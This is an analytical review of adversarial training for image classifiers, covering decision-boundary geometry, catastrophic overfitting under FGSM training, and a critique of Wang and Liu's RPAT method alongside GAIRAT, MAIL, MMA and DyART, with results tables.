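Shamir and colleagues picture this surface as a flat sheet in a room, with cats and dogs scattered across it. They argue that training produces a decision boundary that lies almost along the sheet, rather than one that cuts through it like a wall between the cats and the dogs. The boundary has dimples where it dips slightly below each group of cats and rises slightly above each group of dogs, so all the cats are on one side of it and all the dogs on the other. Bending the boundary a little at each training image is easier than cutting a complicated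 path between the classes within the sheet.

An attacker therefore only has to move a cat a short step straight down, off the sheet, rather than towards the dogs. In this model, the region behind the boundary is huge and consists of "pseudo-dogs", which the network labels as dogs although they look like slightly noisy cats.

Adversarial training deepens the dimples. Suppose the boundary is a distance $d$ below an image of a cat, and an attack moves the image down by $2d$, which puts it $d$ beyond the boundary. Training on the attacked image with the label "cat" pushes the boundary below it. Shamir and colleagues estimate that this makes the dimple about $2d$ deeper. They expect deeper dimples to make training harder and reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because the boundary has to turn more sharply and may miss small groups of images.

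In this model, an image can fail because its dimple is too shallow, or because it is a test image and no training image of its class was close enough to push the boundary away. In both cases, the nearest adversarial example is behind a broad boundary.

The sharper turns are hard to reconcile with the measurements of curvature. If a dimple deepens from $d$ to $3d$ and keeps the same width and shape, the curvature at its lowest point triples. But Paiton and colleagues found less curvature near images after adversarial training. Both could be true if the dimples become wider, or if they have flat bottoms and steep sides. Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary flattens more near images than farther away, which is compatible with flat bottoms, but nobody has measured the sides of a dimple.

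The directions of the perturbations pose another difficulty. Shamir and colleagues report experiments in which adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the sheet, and such perturbations should look like noise. But when Paiton and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the perturbations added wheel-like shapes to some of the ships that it misclassified as cars. If deeper dimples make it harder to reach another class by leaving the sheet, the shortest path may run partly along it.

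### When training misses the boundary inside the budget

Training with a single-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), can produce the kind of failure that the pocket hypothesis describes. A single-step attack takes much less compute than PGD, but it tests only one point, usually at the edge of the budget. The network can learn to classify that point correctly while misclassifying points closer to the image.

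Suppose an image has a logit margin of 3.0. At 3/255 in the attack's direction, the correct class trails by 1.0, and at 8/255 it leads again by 2.0. The FGSM attack goes directly to 8/255, where the model is still correct, so training on that example changes the model little. A multi-step attack that stops at 3/255 succeeds. This pattern, in which a small perturbation fools the model but the full-size one doesn't, is called decision boundary distortion.

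A new boundary near an image often appears suddenly during training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under FGSM jumped while accuracy under PGD collapsed. Cross-sections of the input space showed that a new boundary had formed between the image and the full-size perturbation. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, because the network has overfitted to the training attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

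*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a matching change in the size of the perturbations. Perturbations from a ten-step attack became much smaller as robustness collapsed during FGSM training, but stayed large throughout ten-step training.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

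| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM from a random start | 78.0 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0 | 50.1 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 46.4 |

They also measured how much the loss at the attacked image differed from a straight-line prediction based on the gradient at the original image. The difference rose sharply when FGSM training collapsed but remained negligible under TRADES. Penalising it during single-step training prevented the collapse and gave 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A random start also helps, but according to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's summary of earlier work, collapse still occurs at budgets above 9/255, compared with 6/255 without it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that collapse came sooner with larger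 steps and with training images that have large gradients.

Once the collapse has begun, training does little to reverse it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77% along the way, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, so it gave almost no signal for returning to the robust weights.

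The images with the smallest logit margins before the collapse tended to fail first. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image did. Low margins therefore matter here too, although the new boundary comes from a sharp change in the output within the perturbation budget.

The cause of catastrophic overfitting is still debated. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think it still lacks a systematic explanation. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, they propose that the attack's pattern acts as a weak trigger, like the hidden signals in a backdoored network.

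PGD training largely avoids the problem because each step is smaller than the budget and uses a new gradient. If a boundary starts to form at 3/255, the attack can find it, and the next weight update pushes it away from the image. But a few large steps may not be enough. After the collapse in Pan's network, the network was 86% accurate under a three-step attack, even though a ten-step attack fooled it on most of the images.

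Most of the failures that remain after PGD training are easy to find. In Li and Yu's table, the PGD-trained network has a boundary error of 34.6 points under AutoAttack, and FGSM alone accounts for 27.9 of them, or about 81%. For TRADES, the share is 74%. For most of these images, a single full-size step in the direction of the first gradient is enough to cross the boundary, which would be unlikely if the adversarial examples were in small, scattered pockets. The other images need a longer search, and some of their adversarial examples could still be in such pockets.

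## Testing whether outputs change more where the defence fails

A broad boundary can lie within the budget because an image has a low logit margin or because the margin falls steeply, and its shape isn't enough to tell which. Wang and Liu measured how far an attack moves the logits, and compared images on which an adversarially trained network fails with images on which the network succeeds.

### The assumption that failures are under-learned

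Wang and Liu use "perception" to mean a network's internal response to an image, which in their experiments is the logits. Adversarial training is meant to produce the same answer throughout the ε-ball, and they take this to imply a similar perception throughout the ball. A successful attack then seems to show that the network hasn't finished learning, and the obvious remedy is to train harder on such images. GAIRAT, for example, gives a training image more weight if PGD needs fewer steps to make the network misclassify it. EWAT gives more weight to images for which the network spreads its probability over several classes.

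Wang and Liu call this assumption a consensus, but MMA, one of the methods they list under it, uses smaller perturbations on hard images, which makes the task easier. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes opinions about images near the boundary as divided.

### Three pairings of training and perturbation

The main experiment used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For each test image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, Wang and Liu computed the mean squared change in the logits:

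$$D(x)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\big(z_k(x')-z_k(x)\big)^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. They counted an image as a success if the network labelled its perturbed version correctly and as a failure if it didn't, and averaged $D$ over each group. They did this for three pairings of training method and test perturbation:

| Training | Perturbation at test time | Group with the larger output change |
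|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | Random noise | Failures, by a clear margin |
| Images with random noise | Random noise | Failures, by a smaller margin |
| PGD adversarial training | 20-step PGD | Successes |

The first two results are what the under-learning assumption predicts, but the third is the opposite. After adversarial training, the logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. Wang and Liu found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, with a WideResNet-34-10.

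The first two pairings are a poor baseline for the third, because both the training and the type of perturbation differ. The mismatch has a practical reason, which is that PGD at 8/255 makes an ordinary network misclassify practically every image, leaving no correctly classified images to compare with the failures. But random noise rarely changes a network's prediction, so many of the failures in the noise pairings are probably images that the network misclassifies even without noise. Testing the adversarially trained network with random noise would help to show whether the reversal comes from the training or from the attack. So would attacking the ordinary network with PGD at a budget small enough that it still classifies some images correctly.

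### From a close boundary to over-learning

Wang and Liu conclude from the third pairing that the boundary is misplaced because it lies too close to the failures.

The second conclusion is about the cause. They argue that the network has learned the failures too well, in these steps:

1. Adversarial training pushes the network towards the same response to $x$ and $x'$.
2. As the two responses converge, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation approaches zero.
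3. The network then treats perturbations as noise and ignores the information in them, which could have guided the boundary to a better place.
4. The boundary ends up close to some images and far from others. This makes it more complicated, which reduces accuracy on new images.

The second conclusion needs more evidence than the first. The experiment measured output changes on test images, which the network never trained on. The network may have learned to be too consistent on similar training images and carried this over to the test images, but measurements on test images alone can't establish that.

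There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the perturbation, while training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and one can vanish without the other. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. If another class has the highest logit, $p_y$ is at most one half, so this derivative is at least one half in size. A training image that is misclassified under attack therefore still produces a strong signal to raise the correct logit. The signal may have little effect because gradients from other images change the weights in other directions, but that would be a conflict between images rather than too much consistency.

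### RPAT, the proposed remedy

Wang and Liu want the network's response to change steadily as the perturbation grows. They call this objective Robust Perception. If $\Delta=x'-x$ is the full perturbation and $h$ is the network's response, then a fraction α of the perturbation should produce the same fraction of the response:

$$\|h(x+\alpha\Delta)-h(x)\|=\alpha\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|\qquad\text{for all }\alpha\in[0,1]$$

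Their training method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a penalty for departures from this rule to the usual loss on attacked images. With $\tilde x_i=x_i+\alpha(x_i'-x_i)$ for a point partway along the perturbation, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p(x_i'),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{z(\tilde x_i)-z(x_i)}{\alpha},\ \frac{z(x_i')-z(\tilde x_i)}{1-\alpha}\right)\right]$$

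The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second compares the logits' average rate of change before the intermediate point with their rate after it. The main experiments use λ = 1 and α = 0.5, which puts the intermediate point halfway.

Suppose the correct class's logit is 5.0 at the original image, 4.5 at the midpoint and 3.0 at the attacked image. It changes by −0.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second. Dividing each change by 0.5 gives rates of −1 and −3, whose squared difference is 4. If the midpoint logit were 4.0, the rates would be equal and the penalty for this logit would be zero.

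The penalty would also be zero if the logit were 5.0 at all three points. RPAT penalises bends in the output, whereas Wang and Liu diagnose the problem as the output changing too little. A network can satisfy Robust Perception perfectly if its output doesn't change at all, or if it changes steeply but at a steady rate. Wang and Liu prove that the objective suppresses second-order and higher terms and keeps the slope nearly the same along the perturbation. Their bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope at any input plus a small allowance for variation, so it doesn't limit the steepest slope.

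RPAT applies the penalty to every training image, partly to save computation and partly because images where the defence succeeds are expected to satisfy the rule already. The paper does not report whether RPAT increases the output change on images where the defence fails, which would be the natural test of its explanation.

### Gains from RPAT

Wang and Liu added RPAT to PGD training, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. MART gives misclassified training images an extra penalty, and Consistency-AT encourages similar predictions for attacked versions of two augmentations of the same image. The table gives each method's ResNet-18 results at 8/255 with and without RPAT, with boundary errors based on AutoAttack.

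| Dataset | Base method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 | 36.18 → 35.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.67 → 80.02 | 47.62 → 47.47 | 32.05 → 32.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.93 → 75.44 | 46.70 → 47.03 | 31.23 → 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 83.42 → 84.12 | 47.72 → 48.98 | 35.70 → 35.14 |
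| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 56.56 → 58.22 | 25.02 → 24.88 | 31.54 → 33.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 55.39 → 57.50 | 24.51 → 25.05 | 30.88 → 32.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 49.83 → 50.72 | 25.00 → 25.34 | 24.83 → 25.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 58.53 → 60.33 | 25.39 → 26.31 | 33.14 → 34.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD training | 46.32 → 47.68 | 17.07 → 17.77 | 29.25 → 29.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 46.75 → 48.77 | 16.60 → 16.92 | 30.15 → 31.85 |
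| Tiny-ImageNet | MART | 39.70 → 41.76 | 17.18 → 17.79 | 22.52 → 23.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Consistency-AT | 46.54 → 49.74 | 17.60 → 18.84 | 28.94 → 30.90 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.26 points. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it rose in eleven of twelve, by at most 1.98 points. Each figure averages three runs, but Wang and Liu don't give the spread between them. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) report standard deviations of 0.2 points for PGD training and 0.3 for TRADES with a similar network on CIFAR-10. By that standard, the 1.26-point gain on PGD training is probably real, while the 0.15-point loss on TRADES could easily be due to chance.

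Boundary error rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, because clean accuracy improved more than robust accuracy did. On Tiny-ImageNet with Consistency-AT, for example, clean accuracy rose by 3.20 points and robust accuracy by only 1.24. As a share of correctly labelled images, boundary error stayed at 62%. RPAT does improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy, as intended. But if it worked by moving a misplaced boundary away from images that the network already labels correctly, boundary error should usually fall.

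TRADES should be especially prone to too much consistency because its loss penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the attacked image. RPAT did not improve its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm but improved it by 1.74 points in the ℓ2 norm, so the results don't clearly support or contradict the explanation.

Gains were smaller on a stronger base method, ReBAT, which averages the weights over training and rebalances training against the attack. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.72% to 51.00% with a PreActResNet-18 and from 54.78% to 54.97% with a WideResNet-34-10. The choice of layer made little difference. When Wang and Liu applied the penalty to the outputs of two earlier layers instead of the logits, AutoAttack accuracy with PGD training stayed between 47.89% and 48.02%.

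These gains could come from making the outputs more linear alone. Li and Yu also penalised nonlinearity, but in the loss instead of the logits, and this prevented single-step training from collapsing. Both results could occur without the network having learned its failures too well.

### Images that were wrong before the attack

The objections below, like the boundary errors above, are an independent analysis of Wang and Liu's design and published figures, not findings of theirs.

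Wang and Liu sort images only by the prediction on the perturbed version, so the failures seem to include images that the network misclassified without any attack. Their PGD-trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 17.08% of the test images before any attack and 49.39% under 20-step PGD. Images that were already misclassified should stay misclassified under an attack that raises the loss. If so, they make up 17.08/49.39, or about 35%, of the failures.

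Wang and Liu illustrate an explanation in which the region of correct predictions around an image is too small to contain the ε-ball. This explanation doesn't apply to images that the model misclassifies without any attack, because they have no such region around them. These images count towards natural error, and how far their logits move under attack doesn't help explain why attacks succeed on images the model otherwise classifies correctly.

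The images that were already wrong before the attack could produce the reversal on their own. Suppose the average output change is 2.0 for successes, 2.2 for correctly labelled images that the attack flips, and 1.0 for images that were already wrong. The average over all failures is then about 1.8, lower than for the successes, although the flipped images changed more. More generally, if the already-wrong images change half as much as the successes, the flipped images could change up to 26% more than the successes, and the average over all failures would still be no higher than for the successes.

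Nobody knows whether the misclassified images change less or more. If they change more, removing them would strengthen Wang and Liu's result. Wang and Liu report no comparison restricted to correctly labelled images in the paper or its supplement.

### How a small average change can flip a prediction

The mean squared change covers every logit, but only two of them decide whether a particular rival overtakes the correct class. If the mean squared change is $D$, the correct class's lead over that rival can fall by any amount from zero up to

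$$\sqrt{2CD}$$

For a given $D$, the margin falls most when its two logits move equally far in opposite directions and the others stay still. $D$ therefore gives only an upper bound on the fall, and the bound is loose, especially with many classes. For $D=0.5$, it is 3.2 with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 10 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 14.1 with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are therefore even less informative about the margin than the result on CIFAR-10.

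To change the prediction for an image with a logit margin of $m$, the attack needs a mean squared change of at least $m^2/(2C)$. With ten classes, that is 0.05 for a margin of 1 and 0.45 for a margin of 3. The defence's failures therefore include low-margin images for which a small change is enough, while its successes can include high-margin images whose outputs change a lot. If many failures resembled image B in the earlier three-image example, the average change would be smaller among failures than among successes.

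Low margins alone don't guarantee a lower average fall among the flipped images. As with slopes, falls would have to tend to be larger at higher margins. Wang and Liu's experiment may have detected such a tendency, but their explanation for it is only one of several.

### Why the size of the logits matters

Cross-entropy training could produce this relation between margin and output change by altering the size of the logits around different images. Suppose only two classes matter and the correct class leads by $m'$ at the attacked image. Multiplying all the logits around that image by a factor $s$ gives a loss of

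$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-s\,m'}\big)$$

A larger $s$ reduces the loss when the correct class still has the highest logit under attack, and a smaller $s$ reduces it when another class has a higher one. Training can therefore lower the loss by enlarging the logits around images that withstand the attack and shrinking them around images that don't.

| Correct class at the attacked image | Change to the logits | Loss | Effect on mean squared change |
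|---|---|---|---|
| Leads by 1.0 | doubled | 0.31 → 0.13 | four times as large |
| Trails by 0.4 | halved | 0.91 → 0.80 | one quarter as large |

Neither change moves the boundary, since no such rescaling does. The logits would then move less on failures than on successes, but these small movements would not cause the failures. Both rescalings would result from the attack's success on those images or on similar ones in the training set.

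A real network can't use a separate factor for each image, because all images share the same weights. But it can be less confident in regions where attacks often succeed, and that lower confidence could carry over to nearby test images. The effect should be much weaker under random noise, which flips few predictions. This could explain why the noise pairings show no reversal, although nobody has tested the explanation directly.

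Dividing the output change by the size of the input change would not remove the effect. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score to choose which training images to attack, dividing the distance between the logits of an image and an augmented copy by the distance between the two images. In Wang and Liu's test, every image has the same budget, so the input changes probably differ little in size. The differences in logit size would remain, and the score would still include logits that play no part in the decision.

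Asante and colleagues prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at an image while its logits change arbitrarily fast nearby. Rapid changes in the logits don't always change the prediction, though. If the top logit's lead over the next highest oscillates rapidly between 9 and 11, the slope is steep almost everywhere, but the prediction stays the same.

### Measuring margin and slope separately

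Kanai and colleagues come closest to the measurement that the dispute needs. They estimated slopes from the gradients of individual logits and compared them with the logit margins. With $z_y$ for the correct class's logit, they flagged an image as potentially misclassified if

$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x)\ <\ \epsilon\Big(\max_k\|\nabla z_k(x)\|_1+\|\nabla z_y(x)\|_1\Big)$$

The left-hand side is the margin, and the right-hand side estimates how much of the margin an attacker could remove. This estimate can be too high because it adds the sizes of the two gradients even when both logits move in the same direction. Training methods with more flagged test images tended to have lower AutoAttack accuracy.

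A network can have small loss gradients and still have small margins. On attacked CIFAR-10 training images, the correct class led by 3.66 on average after ordinary adversarial training, but by only 0.26 after GAIRAT and 0.03 after MAIL, another method that puts more weight on images near the boundary. AutoAttack accuracy on test images was 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training, 37.7% for GAIRAT and 39.6% for MAIL. Yet GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest loss gradients of all the methods that Kanai and colleagues tested. Judged by the loss alone, these networks would look unusually stable, even though attacks often succeeded.

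Kanai and colleagues compared these quantities between training methods, however, and the dispute is about failures and successes within one network. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margins and radii within networks, but a close match between the two rankings leaves the slopes open. A more decisive test would go as follows:

1. Fix the weights of an adversarially trained network and keep only the images that it labels correctly without a perturbation.
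2. Record each image's logit margin.
3. For each rival class, run an attack that lowers the correct class's lead over that rival as far as possible. Divide the fall by the size of the perturbation to get the slope, and repeat this at several budgets up to 8/255.
4. Report how slope varies with margin across all the images, before sorting them into failures and successes.

The order matters in the last step because sorting the images into failures and successes first partly determines the result. Among images with the same margin and one rival, those that flip must have had the larger fall. Dividing each fall by the image's own margin doesn't help, since the result is at least 1 for every failure and below 1 for every success. Comparing slope with margin across all the images avoids this problem. If slopes are steeper at low margins, the output changes too much on the vulnerable images. If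 slopes are about the same at every margin, low margins explain most failures. If slopes are gentler at low margins, Wang and Liu's pattern still holds under the control.

One could then count how many failures are due to a small margin and how many to a steep slope. Suppose a typical success has a margin of 4.0 and a slope of 0.40 per 1/255, and a failure has a margin of 2.0 and a slope of 0.30. At 8/255, the failure's margin would fall by 2.4, which is more than it has. It would still fail with the typical slope, which is steeper, but it would succeed with the typical margin. Another failure, with a margin of 4.0 and a slope of 0.60, would succeed with the typical slope. Counting both kinds would reveal a minority of steep-slope failures that an average can hide.

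A clear result in Wang and Liu's favour would still not identify the cause, because smaller logits could produce both gentle slopes and low margins. Testing for over-learning would require following the same training images from epoch to epoch to see whether their robust radii stall or shrink as their outputs become more constant. It would also require training several networks that differ only in how strongly the loss penalises output change. If over-learning keeps the boundary close, a weaker penalty should increase the radii of the failing images.

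## Training methods that try to move the boundary

Several variants of adversarial training treat images near the decision boundary differently from the rest, and each tests an assumption about why attacks succeed on those images. Some give the images more weight in training, which should help if the network has learned too little from them. Others use weaker attacks on them, which should help if full-strength attacks do more harm than good.

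### More weight on images near the boundary

GAIRAT, published in 2021, assumes that a network lacks the capacity to fit every attacked training image, so training should concentrate on the images nearest the boundary. It judges closeness by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify the image. If the attack runs for $K$ steps, the image's weight in the loss is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

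GAIRAT then rescales the weights so they average 1 in each batch. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, which reduces the method to ordinary adversarial training.

The rule gives almost no weight to images that withstand the attack. With ten steps and λ = 0, the weight before rescaling is 0.98 for an image that flips after three steps, 0.02 for one that flips after seven, and about 0.00005 for one that survives all ten. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 and gets nearly the full weight, so the rule also emphasises natural errors.

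MAIL, from the same year, replaces the step count with a margin in probabilities, the correct class's probability minus the highest of the others:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y-\max_{k\neq y}p_k,\qquad \omega\ \propto\ \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

The weight is half its maximum when the margin equals β, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. The three versions of MAIL use the margin at the original image, the margin at the attacked image, or the difference between the two.

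Wang and Liu list AutoAttack results for both methods alongside other treatments of hard images, including Kanai and colleagues' own method, SOVR. SOVR weights all images equally but switches some hard ones to a loss that enlarges their logit margins. The baseline is ordinary adversarial training with the network's weights averaged over the course of training. All results are for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255.

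| Method | Treatment of hard images | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10 boundary error (points) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | same as the rest | 83.50 | 49.89 | 33.61 | 25.83 |
| GAIRAT | more weight | 78.70 | 37.70 | 41.00 | 19.80 |
| MAIL | more weight | 79.50 | 39.60 | 39.90 | 16.70 |
| EWAT | more weight | 82.80 | 48.20 | 34.60 | 23.52 |
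| SOVR | different loss | 81.90 | 49.40 | 32.50 | 24.30 |
| MMA | smaller perturbations | 85.50 | 37.20 | 48.30 | 18.40 |

Wang and Liu collected these scores from several papers and their own runs, so differences of a point or so mean little. The version of a method also matters. For MAIL on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues list 60.74% clean and 22.44% AutoAttack accuracy with a ResNet-18, while Wang and Liu list 46.50% and 16.70%. But GAIRAT and MAIL score more than ten points below the baseline on CIFAR-10, and weight averaging explains only a little of that gap, since Kanai and colleagues measured 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

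A larger network doesn't close the gap. With a WideResNet-34-10, the baseline reaches 52.65%, GAIRAT 41.80% and MAIL 43.30%. Both methods do much worse than equal weighting at either size, which is hard to explain if lack of capacity is the main obstacle and heavier weighting makes better use of the available capacity.

### Why the gains against PGD disappeared

When GAIRAT and MAIL first appeared, they looked better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD. The form of the loss suggests why the advantage didn't survive AutoAttack. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

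$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The attack pushes up the logits of all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability. This works well if one wrong class has most of the remaining probability. If the logits are all close together, the attack divides the perturbation among classes that are unlikely to become the model's prediction.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0.5, the nearest rival has 0.3 and the other eight classes have 0. The nearest rival then gets only 14% of the weight in the gradient. Multiplying every logit by 20 changes no prediction but raises that share to 98%.

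Kanai and colleagues measured very small logit margins in GAIRAT and MAIL networks. These margins result from the weighting, which puts most of the weight on images that the network gets wrong under attack, where smaller logits lower the loss. Small logits affect AutoAttack much less because its targeted attack does not depend on the scale of the logits.

GAIRAT's weights could also make the problem worse. If PGD fails to find an adversarial example for an image during training, GAIRAT gives that image almost no weight, even if a better attack would succeed. Training then does little to push the boundary away from that image.

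These results count against GAIRAT and MAIL, but they're weaker evidence against the idea that hard images need more training. Since the weights have a fixed average, extra weight on some images means less on others, and the harm may come from reducing the weight on images that had been robust. EWAT's weighting did much less damage, and SOVR's 49.4% is slightly above the 48.0% for ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* modifies TRADES to apply a stronger penalty to less robust images instead of weighting the whole loss.

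### A different perturbation for each image

MMA, or max-margin adversarial training, takes the robust radius itself as the target. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-r_\theta(x_i)\}\ +\ \beta\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\mathcal L(x_i,y_i)$$

The first sum adds up how far the radius $r_\theta(x_i)$ of each correctly classified training image falls short of a target $d_{\max}$. The second is the ordinary loss on misclassified images, which MMA doesn't perturb.

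Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training searches for the smallest perturbation that flips each correctly classified image, then trains on the perturbed image. An image 2/255 from the boundary gets a perturbation of about 2/255, where ordinary adversarial training would use 8/255. If the boundary moves farther from the image, the perturbation grows.

MMA has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the table, at 37.20%, even though its approach seems like the obvious way to enlarge small radii. MMA also has the highest clean accuracy and a boundary error of 48.3 points. With the WideResNet-34-10, its AutoAttack accuracy is 43.10%, still more than nine points below the baseline.

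This may be partly because the objective adds up distances, while robust accuracy counts images with a radius above 8/255. Suppose the target is 12/255 and two images have radii of 10/255 and 8.5/255. Their combined shortfall is 5.5/255. If training changes the radii to 12/255 and 7/255, the shortfall drops to 5/255, so the objective improves, but the second image is now vulnerable.

GAIRAT and MMA treat images near the boundary in opposite ways, yet their robust accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, so we can't tell from these results whether such images need more training or less. The two methods do fail differently, because MMA labels many more unperturbed images correctly but leaves more of them close to the boundary.

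### Which way the boundary moves during training

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, directly measured whether training moves the boundary in the intended direction, which can't be determined from final accuracy. They define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's robust radius changes during training. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

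Let $m(x,\theta)$ be the correct class's lead over the highest other class, and $\hat x$ the boundary point closest to the image. In the ℓ2 norm, the speed follows in three steps:

1. The lead is zero at $\hat x$ and has to stay zero as the weights change, because $\hat x$ moves with the boundary. Differentiating with respect to time gives $\nabla_x m\cdot\hat x'+\nabla_\theta m\cdot\theta'=0$, where a prime stands for a rate of change.
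2. The shortest path from the image to the boundary meets it at right angles, so it runs in the direction $-\nabla_x m/\|\nabla_x m\|_2$. The radius therefore grows at the rate $-\nabla_x m\cdot\hat x'/\|\nabla_x m\|_2$.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second removes the unknown movement of $\hat x$.

For a general ℓp norm, the denominator becomes the dual norm:

$$s=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}$$

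The speed at which the boundary moves is the rate at which the update raises the correct class's lead at the boundary point, divided by the slope of the lead there. If an update raises the lead by 0.1 and the slope is 0.25 per 1/255, the boundary moves out by about 0.4/255. If the slope is 0.50 per 1/255, it moves half as far.

For a given change in the lead, a flatter output makes the boundary move farther, whether the update is helpful or harmful. This complicates Wang and Liu's claim that a too-constant output stops training from moving the boundary to a better place. Flat outputs might still limit how far the boundary moves if training also changed the lead less, but that would have to be measured separately.

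An update can be harmful to an image because it comes from a whole batch. In gradient descent, $\theta'$ is minus the average gradient of the loss, so the speed for image $i$ in a batch of $n$ is

$$s_i=-\frac{1}{n\,\|\nabla_x m_i(\hat x_i)\|_q}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta m_i(\hat x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x_j',y_j)$$

Training on image $i$ usually pushes its boundary outwards, but the combined effect of training on the other images in the batch can outweigh this.

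Xu and colleagues found that an adversarial training update often moves the decision boundary closer to images in the batch that produced it. They tested two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One had been trained normally and had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The other had been trained adversarially and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They applied one update of ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 to each network, using FAB to find the closest boundary points. Among correctly classified images in the batch that were less than 8/255 from the boundary, the boundary moved towards 28.8% in the normally trained network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one.

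The decision boundary moved closer to more than a quarter of the vulnerable images when the network trained on them. Neither account of boundary error predicts this on its own. An image could keep a small radius because training on other images moves the boundary back toward it, whether the network's output near it is steep or flat.

However, the measurement covers only one update on one batch per network, and the speeds are instantaneous. Images that lose margin on one batch may regain it on the next, and about 70% of vulnerable images gained margin. Testing whether the conflict causes the final boundary error would require following the same images throughout training to see whether those that often lose margin stay vulnerable. FAB also sometimes finds a boundary point that is only locally the closest. The formula still holds there, but it describes the movement of that part of the boundary.

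Xu and colleagues' own training method, DyART, acts on the radius $R$ through a cost that falls as the radius grows:

$$h(R)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}\ \text{ if } R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The cutoff $r_0$ excludes images that are already far from the boundary. Below the cutoff, the curve is steepest at small radii, so the images closest to the boundary have priority. With α = 0.25 per 1/255, for example, a small increase in a radius of 2/255 reduces the loss 7.4 times as much as the same increase in a radius of 10/255. MMA's objective would weight the two increases equally if both radii were below the target.

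Running FAB on every batch would take too long, so DyART replaces the radius with a smooth lower bound that is easier to compute. Xu and colleagues report that DyART reduces the conflict and improves robustness over earlier methods at various budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

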